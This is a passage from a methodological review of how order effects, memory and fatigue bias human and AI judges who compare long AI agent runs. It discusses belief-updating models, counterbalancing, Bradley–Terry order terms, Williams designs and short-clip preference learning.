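Miller and Campbell found that after a week's gap, people remembered much more about the side they had heard last, which could explain the recency effect. But differences in memory did not account for the primacy effect, and Miller and Campbell suspected that how readily people accepted what they heard also mattered.

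Hastie and Park's distinction between on-line and memory-based judgments offers an explanation. An opinion formed during the plaintiff's case can fade at a different rate from the memory of the testimony. In tasks where people give a judgment after each piece of evidence, how much they recall has not correlated with the order effect.

If reviewers of agent runs form verdicts as they read, testing their memory of a run won't show whether order affected their verdict. Taking notes would preserve the facts, but it might not change an opinion the reviewer formed in the first ten minutes.

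Effort may also matter. Smith describes work by Duane Wegener and colleagues in which people who were able and motivated to think about a message tended to show primacy, while others tended to show recency. Tetlock and colleagues found instead that both effects shrank when people felt responsible for the decision. A conscientious reviewer might therefore favor early information or be less biased overall, while a tired one seems more likely to favor later information.

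### Updating an opinion piece by piece

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how opinions change as people take in evidence. The previous section used a simple version of it for video quality. The general equation is

$$C_n = C_{n-1} + w_n\,[s(E_n) - R_n].$$

Here $C_n$ is the person's belief after $n$ pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s(E_n)$ is the strength of the latest piece. The person compares this strength with a reference point $R_n$, and $w_n$ is the weight of the adjustment.

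The weight $w_n$ depends on the current belief, $C_{n-1}$. If the evidence lowers the belief, $w_n$ equals $C_{n-1}$. If the evidence raises it, $w_n$ equals the remaining distance to certainty, $1 - C_{n-1}$. A favorable argument therefore has little effect on someone who is already convinced, but an unfavorable one can change their mind a lot. *Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) identifies this weighting as the mechanism that produces order effects in the model.

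Suppose someone's belief in a claim starts at 0.5, and they hear one argument for it (strength +0.4) and one against it (strength −0.4), with a reference point of zero. If the argument in favor comes first, belief rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.70$ and then falls to $0.70 - 0.70 \times 0.4 = 0.42$. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. Either way, the person ends up leaning toward the side they heard last, even though they have forgotten nothing.

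Physicians' estimates in a 1998 study by Bergus and colleagues fit this rule well. The 315 physicians judged how likely it was that a woman had an infection, starting from an average of 67%. Those who read her history and physical exam first raised their estimate to 78%, then lowered it to 51% after reading the laboratory results. Those who read the laboratory results first lowered their estimate to 44%, then raised it to 59%. The laboratory results lowered the current estimate by about 34% of its value when they came first and 35% when they came last, close to the constant share that the model predicts. The fit is rougher for the history and exam, which closed 33% of the gap between the current estimate and 100% when they came first and 27% when they came last.

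However, Heard and colleagues later presented the information in this task in different formats and found no order effect.

The reference point can also change the result. If it equals their current belief, people move part of the way toward each new piece of evidence, as in the video example. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which an argument must reach a minimum acceptable strength. An argument of strength 0.2 would then lower belief if the listener expected at least 0.3. In experiments on two-sided disputes, a weak case often increased people's confidence in the opposing side, especially after a strong first case. By the same logic, a decent second transcript might look poor to a reviewer who has just read an excellent one.

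### Judging along the way and judging at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished between judging *step by step*, after each piece of evidence, and judging at the *end of the sequence*. They expected that someone who judges only at the end of a short, simple task would start from the first piece of evidence and make a single adjustment for everything else.

Suppose a person sees three pieces of evidence worth 80, 40 and 40, or the same three in reverse, and always moves their judgment halfway toward new evidence. When they judge at the end, they start from the first piece and move halfway toward the average of the other two.

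| Order of the evidence | Step by step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 40, 40 | 80, then 60, then 50 | 80, then 60 |
| 40, 40, 80 | 40, then 40, then 60 | 40, then 50 |

When the opinion is updated step by step, it ends up higher if the 80 comes last (recency), because the last piece of evidence has half the weight. When the opinion is formed only at the end, it is higher if the 80 comes first (primacy), because the first piece has half the weight. The evidence and the size of the adjustments are the same in both methods.

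Earlier research on how people combine information found a similar pattern. *Number averaging behavior* notes that primacy could generally be expected only when people gave one final response after seeing everything. Other ways of responding produced recency or no effect.

For complex material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency with both methods. They reasoned that people can't keep so much information in mind until the end, so they update their opinion along the way even if nobody asks them to. But they also thought people become less sensitive to new evidence during a long series, which would favor primacy. An agent transcript with hundreds of steps is both complex and long, so the model gives no clear prediction about which part will matter most.

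### What tests of the model have found

Several results support the model's account of recency. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), people gave more weight to later evidence when the pieces of evidence pointed in different directions. This effect was larger when the pieces differed more in strength, as the model predicts, and it persisted after training.

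Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* directly compared the two ways of judging. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case loosely based on Sally Clark's, an English mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. The prosecution and the defense each had four pieces of evidence. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other saw each side's evidence as a set and judged after each set.

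People who judged every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did, and their verdicts shifted too. For people who judged whole sets, order made no significant difference to the estimates or the verdicts, although Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency for complex cases like this one. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who saw a whole set at once may have built a coherent story from it, so the order of the sets mattered less.

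In a second study, 93 people judged one side's evidence piece by piece and then saw all of the other side's evidence at once. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defense did. This difference was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favor of the side that came first to 15 points in favor of the side that came last, so the recency effect may have weakened without disappearing.

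The step-by-step ratings also suggest that the recency arose because the same evidence seemed stronger or weaker to people depending on when it came. Qiao and Lagnado asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the next rating should be. The actual ratings were generally close to these predictions. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in any order as long as the strength of each piece stays the same, so people who followed it would show an order effect only if that strength changed with the order.

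Experience with evidence doesn't seem to prevent order effects. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. The part that came last had more influence on the final rating of guilt. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

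For half of the cases, participants also rated the suspect's guilt after the first part, which made their final rating lean further toward the second part. For instance, when the exonerating part came last, people who had already given a rating found the suspect less guilty than people who had read the first part without rating it. Burns and colleagues describe similar results for arguments about changing one's behavior, where rating the first argument reduced its influence on the final judgment.

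These results are hard to reconcile with Qiao and Lagnado's. Their participants who judged whole sets also gave a rating after the first side and again at the end, but showed no reliable order effect. The two studies used different cases, and Qiao and Lagnado's extra questions about each set may have made people think more carefully. In Wojciechowski's study, people read the booklets at home, so the researchers could not check that everyone read the parts in order.

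An experiment on medical diagnosis contradicted the model's prediction. In *Parallel Belief Updating in Sequential Diagnostic Reasoning*, Jahn, Stahnke and Rebitschek (2014) asked 38 students which of four chemicals had made a patient ill. The students saw four symptoms one at a time and rated the probability of every chemical after each symptom. In the most informative trials, the symptoms supported two chemicals equally, so only their order could favor one of them. The model predicts recency or no bias when people judge step by step, but students chose the chemical that the first symptom favored in 63% of these trials.

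Jahn and colleagues think the students interpreted ambiguous symptoms as support for whichever chemical already seemed most likely. Agent transcripts also contain many ambiguous steps. If an agent opens the same file three times, a reviewer who already trusts it may see careful checking, while one who doesn't may see confusion. Rating each step would not necessarily correct that early impression.

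Whether the evidence is positive or negative may matter too. Burns and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran two new ones, and found that negative material had a stronger effect on the positive material that followed it than the reverse. The belief-adjustment model predicts this only if the negative material is further from people's initial opinion, so negative information might carry over more than the model generally predicts.

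### One transcript today and the other tomorrow

Suppose that today a reviewer reads the transcript of run X, in which the agent misses the email. Tomorrow they read run Y and immediately decide which agent did better. The experiments above didn't involve comparing agent runs, so applying them here is an inference.

This timetable is closest to the third row of Miller and Campbell's results, with a gap between the two blocks but no wait before the verdict. Run Y should therefore have more influence, but that doesn't mean the reviewer will prefer it. In a trial, each side presents arguments in its own favor, so forgetting a case hurts that side. A transcript also contains the agent's mistakes. By tomorrow the reviewer may only vaguely remember the missed email in X but clearly remember the ten minutes that Y's agent spent fumbling with the form, which would help X, the worse run. If X had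 been the better run, the reviewer might instead have forgotten what made it good. This fits the sensation-weighting model, in which a faded impression moves toward the judge's usual standard, whether it started above or below it.

Waiting another day before deciding would probably reduce the difference between the two memories, as it did in the forgetting-curve example. But the reviewer would also remember less about both runs, so the verdict might become less biased but more random. Rereading the transcript of X would avoid this.

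The reviewer could also score X today. They would then form their opinion on-line, while the details were fresh, so it would depend less on what they remember tomorrow. Scoring X might also change its influence, since rating the first part of a case reduced that part's influence in some of the experiments. But those participants were combining two parts into one judgment, whereas the reviewer has to keep two runs separate.

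How the reviewer reads each transcript may matter as much as the delay. Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that if the reviewer reads X from start to finish today but rates every step of Y tomorrow, Y could gain extra influence from the method alone. The reviewer should therefore judge both transcripts the same way, either step by step or as a whole.

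## What does counterbalancing correct, and what does it leave?

Even a reviewer who judges both transcripts the same way has to read one of them first. In *counterbalancing*, researchers show each output first as often as second. If judges favor whichever transcript they read second, both agents then benefit equally often. The individual verdicts are as biased as before, but the bias no longer helps one agent more than the other.

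The experiments with people in this section used spots of light, circles and short translations, and the one swap test on agent runs used an AI judge. None of the evidence comes from people comparing forty-minute recordings.

### Arranging the viewings

The simplest method is to flip a coin before each comparison to decide which recording plays first. This takes no extra work, but a small study can still end up unbalanced. If 20 people judge the same pair, there is a 12% chance that one of the recordings plays first at least 14 times. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) similarly notes that a random order in sports competitions is fair on average, but any single competition has to use one particular order.

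Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of judges for each order in advance, so that ten randomly chosen judges watch X then Y and the other ten watch Y then X. Assigning judges this way takes no longer than flipping coins. Each judge watches for 80 minutes, so 20 verdicts on one pair take about 27 hours of viewing. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and judging all of them would take 960 hours.

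Each judge could instead compare the pair in both orders, so that a difference between the two verdicts can't come from differences between people. But each judge then has to watch for 160 minutes, and the same 27 hours of viewing produce 20 verdicts from only ten people.

The bigger problem is that judges start the second round remembering how both runs end and which one they chose. They may repeat that choice to be consistent or because they remember their reasons, which would make the order effect look smaller than it is for people who see the pair once. Some judges might instead notice the missed email on the second viewing and change their minds, which would look like an order effect even if order had no influence. A break of several weeks would help, but a distinctive forty-minute run may be easier to recognize than a short answer.

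A second opinion from the same person also adds less information than one from someone new. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations from 0 to 100 and saw some of them twice. When they saw one translation at a time, a translator's two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average, while scores from two different translators differed by 20.0. Either memory or stable personal standards could explain this.

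### More than two outputs

If each judge watches recordings of four agents, A to D, there are 24 possible orders. A *Latin square* is a smaller set of orders in which every agent appears once in every position. The easiest way to make one is to rotate the list, which gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. This balances position, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes directly after B. If A is so good that whatever follows it looks poor, judges will underrate B the most.

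A *Williams design* prevents this. With four agents, one such design is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each agent still appears once in every position, and comes directly after every other agent exactly once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls such a design balanced with respect to first-order carryover effects, meaning the effects of whatever came immediately before. Williams (1949) found in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* that such a design needs as many orders as treatments if the number of treatments is even, and twice as many if it is odd.

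With one judge per order, comparing four agents therefore requires four judges and about 11 hours of viewing, while comparing five requires ten judges and 33 hours. If judges compare each recording with the one before it, the four-agent design covers all 12 ordered pairs in 16 viewings, whereas showing every pair separately would take 24. But each judge has to watch for two hours and 40 minutes, and two verdicts that share a recording are not independent.

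Williams also described designs that balance the effects of all earlier treatments, not just the most recent one. For four agents, these designs need 12 orders and 32 hours of viewing.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers can also estimate the order effect. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model by adding a constant for order:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + b\,x.$$

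Here $x$ is 1 if output $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive $b$ favors the first output and a negative $b$ the second. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) uses this kind of model for chess, where White moves first and has an advantage.

Suppose 60% of judges would prefer run Y to run X if order had no effect. The scores then differ by 0.405. The table shows what happens when judges favor the recording that plays first.

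| Order term $b$ | Y preferred when it plays first | Y preferred when it plays second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 71.2% | 47.6% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.9% | 54.3% |

Even the smaller bias makes Y lose narrowly when it plays second, but Y wins in every row when the two orders are averaged. Both runs get the same bonus for playing first, so the better run wins more often when it plays first than the worse run does. With an order term of 2, Y wins 91.7% of the time when it plays first, and X wins 83.1% of the time when it plays first. Y therefore wins 16.9% of the time when it plays second, and its average over the two orders is 54.3%.

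However, averaging the percentages from the two orders shrinks Y's lead. If researchers fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the average of 54.3%, the lead is 0.17, or 30 Elo points, instead of the true 0.405, or 70 points. They can recover the true lead by averaging the log-odds instead. With an order term of 2, the log-odds are 2.405 and −1.595, which average 0.405. Fitting the model with the order term also recovers the true lead.

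Averaging percentages also distorts some gaps more than others. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one set of Bradley–Terry scores generally can't reproduce the averaged percentages. Suppose agent A is truly 1 unit better than B, B is 1 unit better than C, and the order term is 2. The averaged percentages imply gaps of 0.45 from A to B and from B to C, but 1.05 from A to C. The two smaller gaps add up to only 0.90, so any set of scores will get at least one pair wrong.

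Glickman describes a 1988 model that includes both ties and a constant order effect. Its odds of a win against a loss are the same as in Davidson and Beaver's model, so researchers can leave out the ties and still estimate the order term.

### When the bias depends on quality

With a constant order term, coming first has the same effect on every pair. In Hellström's sensation-weighting model, the effect depends on how good the two outputs are. The next table compares an output worth 80 with one worth 76, using the weights (0.6 for the first output and 0.8 for the second) and reference level (50) from the earlier examples.

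| First, then second | First blend | Second blend | $d$ | Which seems better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, then 76 | 68 | 70.8 | −2.8 | 76 |
| 76, then 80 | 65.6 | 74 | −8.4 | 80 |

The second output wins in both orders. The better output loses by 2.8 when it comes first and wins by 8.4 when it comes second, so its average lead is 2.8, or 70% of the true difference of 4.

The figure of 0.7 is the average of the two weights. For any outputs A and B, A's average lead is

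$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\,(\psi_A-\psi_B),$$

because the reference level adds as much to A's lead in one order as it takes away in the other. Every lead shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking stays correct. But the size of the leads depends on the judges' memories as well as on the agents. If longer recordings reduced the first weight to 0.4, the same difference of 4 would average 2.4.

This calculation uses the size of each lead, but a judge who only clicks "A" or "B" doesn't report it. If verdicts had no noise, each output would win in one order, and the count would be a tie. Some noise helps separate the two outputs, because it reverses a narrow loss of 2.8 more often than a clear one of 8.4. A scale that runs from "slightly better" to "much better" would preserve more of the difference.

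What remains after averaging is the part of the verdict that depends on order:

$$(s_1-s_2)\left(\frac{\psi_A+\psi_B}{2}-\psi_r\right).$$

For the pair above, this is −0.2 × 28 = −5.6, which favors the second output. For outputs worth 24 and 20, it is +5.6, which favors the first. If a study contains equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, a constant order term will be estimated near zero, even though order shifts every verdict by 5.6.

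A study can also look balanced when it isn't. Suppose a newer agent and an older one do equally well on ten easy tasks, where both deserve a score of 80, and equally badly on ten hard tasks, where both deserve 20. The newer agent's recording plays second for the easy tasks and first for the hard ones. Each agent plays first ten times, but if raters favor the second recording when both are good and the first when both are bad, the newer agent has the advantage every time and could win all 20 comparisons. Researchers therefore need to balance the order within each pair, or at least within each level of quality.

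Some direct evidence counts against a constant term, although it comes from very simple stimuli. In *Time- and space-order effects in timed brightness discrimination of paired visual stimuli* (Patching, Englund and Hellström, 2008), 40 people saw two spots of light in succession, each for a fifth of a second, and judged which was brighter. When the spots were 3.2 seconds apart, the log-odds of choosing the first one fell from 0.11 for the dimmest pairs to −0.27 for the brightest. Half the participants used reversed response keys, which made no reliable difference, so slot bias is an unlikely explanation.

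The first spot had significantly less weight than the second at all four gaps, and the difference was about twice as large at 3.2 seconds as at 0.4. However, a direct test of whether the pair's overall brightness affected the answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056 at the longest gap). Among another 40 people who saw the spots side by side, the two weights did not differ reliably.

Glickman's version of the model allows for this kind of variation. He replaces the constant with

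$$\alpha_0+\alpha_1\,\frac{\theta_i+\theta_j}{2},$$

so the advantage of going first can grow or shrink with the average strength of the two players. This has the same form as the order part of the sensation-weighting model, which is also a constant plus a multiple of the pair's average quality. His motivation was that stronger chess players may make better use of the first move. In 11,802 games that one side won, White's advantage seemed to increase slightly among the highest-rated players, but he calls these results less conclusive than those for draws. For agent runs, researchers could fit the same formula to comparisons of good pairs and bad pairs. Under the sensation-weighting model, $\alpha_1$ should be negative if the first recording has less weight.

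### A swap test on agent runs

The developers of *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents, used a simple way to separate differences between runs from the effect of order. Their AI judge compares two runs and gives a score that is positive if the second agent did better. They write $s(A,B)$ for the score when A comes first and $s(B,A)$ for the score when B does, then calculate

$$\text{effect}=\frac{s(A,B)-s(B,A)}{2},\qquad \text{residual}=\frac{s(A,B)+s(B,A)}{2}.$$

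If order has no influence, swapping the agents only reverses the sign of the score, so the residual is zero. In the example with outputs worth 80 and 76, where A is the better one, the scores are 2.8 and 8.4. The effect is −2.8, meaning that A leads by 2.8, and the residual is 5.6. The bias is therefore twice the difference the judge is supposed to measure.

The benchmark's results look much better. One test compared runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on five aspects of their work. The effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 in favor of Opus, and no residual was larger than 0.03. The other test compared two sets of runs by the same model, GLM-5.1. The largest residual was 0.04, but the quality of the end result differed by 0.20. Since the model was the same, the 0.20 difference must come from variation between runs or from the judge.

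These small residuals are weak evidence about people. The AI judge also received a written review of each run, with instructions to rely mainly on the reviews and consult the runs only to check details. Swapping the agents left the reviews unchanged, so the test mostly measured bias in the final comparison. The published scores are also averages over tasks, so opposite biases for good and bad runs could cancel out.

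### Estimating the order effect without swapping

Researchers don't always need to show every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. In DIAL, Cai and colleagues model each AI judge's order bias as a constant specific to that judge. They prove that researchers can sometimes separate this bias from quality even if every pair appears in only one order.

Three agents are enough to separate the order effect from quality. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C. The log-odds of preferring the first output are 0.9 for A against B, 0.9 for B against C, and 1.3 for A against C. If only quality mattered, the first two numbers would add up to the third, but they add up to 1.8. That sum includes the order term twice and the 1.3 includes it once, so the order term must be the difference, 0.5. Subtracting it from each number leaves true quality gaps of 0.4, 0.4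 and 0.8.

The order effect can't be separated from the agents' scores if every comparison has an old agent first and a new agent second. An advantage for coming first would then have the same effect on the results as higher scores for all the old agents, and more comparisons in that order wouldn't help. Swapping the order in some comparisons would solve the problem, although the estimate of the order effect will be imprecise if only a few are swapped.

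Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments of chatbot answers from 21 AI judges, which saw every pair in both orders. They used five order-sensitive judges to simulate a study in which only 5% of comparisons had the opposite order from the rest. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the methods that included a term for order remained stable.

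Two assumptions limit this method's usefulness for long recordings. The order term is constant, so it can't represent a bias that reverses between good and bad pairs. If such a bias exists, the gaps between three agents might not add up, and a constant term couldn't account for the discrepancy. The model also gives human comparisons no order term. It adjusts the AI judges to match the human verdicts, so any order effect in those verdicts would carry over to the final scores.

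### Carryover and fatigue

*Carryover* is the influence of one viewing on how a judge perceives or rates the next. When judges compare agent runs, much of it may come from learning about the task. A judge who watches run Y first sees the agent read the email and change the amount, so they know what to look for in run X. A judge who watches X first may not realize that the email matters until 40 minutes after the agent in X missed it, and by then they may not remember whether that agent opened it.

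Suppose 80% of judges prefer Y when they watch it first, but only 40% do when they watch X first. The average is 60%, and a model with a constant order term would estimate a bonus of 0.9 log-odds for playing first. But the judges who watched Y first were better informed, so their 80% is probably closer to what a careful reviewer would decide. Averaging mixes their verdicts with uninformed ones, so it would be better to tell all the judges about the email before they watch either recording.

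Contrast is another form of carryover. Zouhar and colleagues showed translators up to four translations on one screen and found that a translation's position made very little difference to its score. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered the scores of the others slightly but consistently. These were short texts that people could reread, so the size of the effect may differ for recordings.

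In a drug trial, researchers can reduce carryover by waiting until the first drug has left the patient's body. A long wait between recordings would also weaken the judge's memory of the first one, which the judge needs for the comparison.

Fatigue creates a similar conflict. ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the main standard for laboratory tests of picture quality, limits sessions to about thirty minutes, according to the video company Fora Soft. A forty-minute recording is already longer than that, and watching two such recordings in both orders would take more than five sessions. Breaks reduce fatigue but give judges more time to forget.

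Counterbalancing makes each agent's run equally likely to be judged by someone tired, but it doesn't restore their attention. If judges miss half of the mistakes in whichever run they watch second, a run with many mistakes benefits more from being second than a run with few. The better run may still win on average, but by a smaller margin than it should.

### When judges score one output at a time

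Having judges score each recording separately doesn't remove order effects. Wang and Pananjady found them when they asked 240 people to look at five circles, one at a time, and estimate how large each was relative to the whole set. People couldn't go back, and the study used all 120 possible orders. Scores were closer together at the beginning, presumably because people were saving the extreme scores for later. Appearing late raised the largest circle's score and lowered the scores of the two smallest.

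The scores also depended on what people had already seen. In another experiment, two groups of 25 people scored the same five large circles. The group that had just seen five small circles gave an average score of 8.99 out of 10, and the group that had just seen the large ones gave 6.78.

This can even lead people to give scores that contradict what they remember. Fifty people saw the smallest circle first, then the three largest in increasing order, then the second smallest. Afterward, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of these 25 gave scores that did not reflect this.

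Wang and Pananjady explain the pattern with a simple model. If the $t$-th item ranks $r$-th from the bottom among the items so far, its score is

$$y_t=\frac{r}{t+1}$$

plus some noise. The first item always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. In the sequence above, the last circle ranks second from the bottom among five, so it gets 2/6, or 1/3, although it is larger than the first. This way of scoring is reasonable for someone who can't see what comes next. If all orders are equally likely, it gives the smallest average squared error in estimating each item's place in the full set.

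The model also provides a correction, which treats each score as a position among the items so far. The five circles should get scores of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1/3. Multiplying each score by $t+1$ gives ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. The second, third and fourth circles each go at the top of the list, and the fifth goes just above the first, which restores the true order. Real scores are noisy, so Wang and Pananjady's algorithm uses the closest match. They report that its rankings were often more accurate than those from the raw scores, both in simulations and in their data from people.

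But the correction assumes that judges know how each new item ranks among the earlier ones. Half of the 50 people above could not correctly recall which of two circles was larger after seeing only three others in between. Someone who has watched five agent runs over several days may be even less sure. The correction also depends on the order in which each judge saw the outputs, so researchers should record it.

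### Excluding biased judges

Researchers can also discard the verdicts of people who seem to choose by position. This makes sense for someone who always clicks the same button, because in a counterbalanced study that person gives each output the same number of votes and pulls the result toward 50%. If 10% of judges do this, a true preference of 60% appears as 59%.

Smaller biases are much harder to detect. Suppose each judge makes 20 comparisons, and researchers exclude anyone who chooses the same position at least 15 times. They will exclude about 4% of unbiased judges, but only 13% of those who choose the second recording 60% of the time. With forty-minute recordings, even this test requires about 27 hours of viewing per judge.

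The test also detects only a consistent preference for one position. A judge who favors the second of two good runs and the first of two bad ones can choose each position equally often and pass. If nearly all judges share a moderate bias, excluding the most biased ones leaves most of it in place, so balancing the order works better than excluding judges.

### Why an early failure stays underweighted

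Counterbalancing changes the order in which judges see the recordings, but not the order of events within each one. In run X, the missed email comes early and the neat finish comes last whether judges see the run first or second, so judges who give too little weight to early events will underweight the missed email in both cases.

Suppose X would deserve a score of 85 without the missed email, which should cost it 30 points, and Y deserves 70. Y should therefore win by 15. When X plays second, the mistake is 26 minutes old at the time of the verdict, and judges deduct only 10 points for it. When X plays first, the mistake is 66 minutes old, and they deduct only 5. (These deductions are invented, and the example leaves out every other order effect.)

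| Order | Score for X | Score for Y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 80 | 70 | X by 10 |
| Y, then X | 75 | 70 | X by 5 |
| Average | 77.5 | 70 | X by 7.5 |
| With the full deduction | 55 | 70 | Y by 15 |

The average of two deductions that are too small is also too small. More judges would make the estimate of 7.5 more precise but no more accurate. The residual in a swap test would be only 2.5, so the worse run would win in both orders and the result would look reliable.

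An order term in the Bradley–Terry model can account for the difference between the two orders, but X's score will still be too high. A Williams design also leaves X's score too high, because every recording keeps its own beginning and end wherever it appears in the sequence.

To detect this bias, researchers could change the recording itself, making two versions of a run in which the same mistake does the same damage but happens at different times, much as the television engineers moved a distortion from the start of a clip to the end. They could also compare the verdicts with an independent check of the outcome, such as whether the agent claimed the right amount.

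## Can shorter clips, better displays or AI judges take the load off memory?

Judges give an early failure less weight partly because they have half forgotten it by the time they decide. To make the comparison depend less on memory, researchers can try cutting the recordings into short clips, showing both recordings at once with replay controls, or having an AI model compare them. They have mostly tried these remedies on clips of a few seconds, edited videos of a few minutes and short written answers. AI judges assessed the long computer recordings in this section one at a time.

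### Short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and simple video games. A judge can keep two clips that short in mind and rewatch them in a few seconds.

Short clips mainly help judges remember what happened within each output. Order can still affect comparisons of clips this short, as it did for Hellström's jingles.

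They also help with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a verdict. The usual training recipe adds up the rewards of all the steps in a segment. Suppose that each step has its own adjustable reward, and that the model gave a probability of $P$ to the choice the judge made. One training update then raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment by

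$$\eta(1-P)$$

and lowers the reward of every step in the other segment by the same amount, where $\eta$ sets the size of the updates. If a judge prefers run X, in which the agent misses the email, the update raises the reward for missing the email exactly as much as the reward for the neat finish. With two-second clips, a verdict affects the rewards for only two seconds of each run.

Long recordings would cause this problem even for a judge with a perfect memory. Suppose the quality of the work varies randomly from second to second with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one agent makes a mistake that costs 5 points. The difference between the total scores of two $n$-second clips then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. For two-second clips this is 2, so the clip with the mistake loses 99% of the time. For forty-minute recordings it is 69, so the recording with the mistake loses only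 53% of the time. Researchers would need a very large number of verdicts on whole recordings to detect the mistake.

However, judges can't see later consequences with short clips. In a two-second clip from minute 14 of run X, a notification appears while the agent keeps typing. In a clip from run Y, the agent leaves a half-finished form to open its mailbox. A judge who sees only these clips may well prefer X, because its agent seems to be making progress. A clip of the last two seconds doesn't help either, since X ends with a tidy form and nothing on the screen shows that the amount is wrong.

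Lù and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with an AI judge. Their recordings show people, not agents, doing office and design tasks, but have the same format as an agent run. Annotators recorded pairs of closely related tasks, and the researchers created failures by swapping the instructions within each pair. Each failure is therefore competent work that doesn't quite match the request. When the judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, its *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 49.1%. Guessing gives 50%.

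Longer clips would show more of the consequences but would again make judges rely more on memory. A five-minute clip could show the email arriving and the agent ignoring it, but not the wrong amount at minute 39. Telling the judge in advance that the email changes the amount would let them recognize the mistake even in a clip of a few seconds, but someone has to know this first.

Cutting up recordings doesn't necessarily save time. A forty-minute recording contains 1,200 two-second clips. Comparing each one with a clip from the other run would take almost seven hours at 20 seconds per comparison, whereas watching both recordings takes 80 minutes. In practice, developers compare a sample of clips and rely on the reward model to generalize. A random sample of 100 clips from run X has an 8% chance of including any particular clip.

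### Two players on one screen

A display can reduce the need for memory without cutting anything out. In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) asked seven people to compare videos from six AI video generators. The clips lasted 5 to 8 seconds and played side by side. The vote buttons unlocked 10 seconds after both clips had loaded and started playing, which gave each clip time to play through at least once. One key paused both clips and another restarted both. The software randomized which clip appeared on the left in each pair.

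These rules prevent people from voting after watching only one clip, and with synchronized playback, neither clip is an older memory than the other. Even so, two annotators chose the same clip only 67% of the time on average. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 90% of the time, though they may have remembered a few of their earlier choices.

Such rules are hard to apply to agent runs because the recordings take so long to watch. For 750 pairs, a ten-second minimum adds up to about two hours per person. Watching forty-minute recordings to the end would take 500 hours, even with both recordings in a pair playing at once. Diao and colleagues used synchronized players for somewhat longer videos, with a median target length of about two minutes and targets of more than five minutes in 38 of their 239 tasks.

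Side-by-side viewing replaces the problem of memory with one of divided attention. Suppose a judge looks at the left recording for 10 seconds, then the right one for 10 seconds, and so on. A notification that stays on one screen for 4 seconds will sometimes appear and disappear while the judge is looking at the other. If looks last $L$ seconds and the event lasts $e$ seconds, with $e$ shorter than $L$, the chance of missing it completely is

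$$\frac{L-e}{2L},$$

which is 30% here. (A sudden change can attract attention from the side, so the real figure may be lower.) A judge who watches the recordings one after the other has a better chance of seeing the notification but has to remember it for longer.

In the earlier experiments with color patterns and spots of light, the difference between the two weights nearly disappeared when people saw both items side by side. These results show that side-by-side display can reduce order effects, but not how much it would help with long outputs, because a viewer can take in two spots of light at a glance but not two screen recordings.

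Side-by-side viewing can also introduce slot bias. If people look at the left video first or more often, they may notice more of its flaws or more of its strengths. *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared videos edited by a professional with videos edited by an AI model. The videos were usually one to three minutes long, and both edits in a pair were meant to convey a message such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". For each of 90 pairs, three people watched both edits side by side, and they preferred the professional's in 56.7% of their first choices.

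Ogata and colleagues describe the professional's edit as Video A and the model's as Video B, and don't mention swapping them. If the labels never changed, a habit of choosing A 57% of the time would produce the same result even if the edits were equally good. The ratings of separate aspects make this less likely. The professional edits' lead over the model's was largest for shot order and conveying the message, and smallest for smooth transitions. A simple habit of favoring A should have raised all of these ratings by similar amounts. Randomizing the sides would still have been an easy precaution.

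Replay controls let judges check details they have forgotten, but only judges who already suspect a problem will go back and look for it.

### Keyframes and highlighted differences

Software can point out moments that deserve a second look, even when judges suspect nothing. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) developed such a system for recordings of robots. They first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of recordings in which a robot arm moved cans from a table into bins. The participants used a plain interface modeled on the one from Christiano's study and took about 26 seconds per pair.

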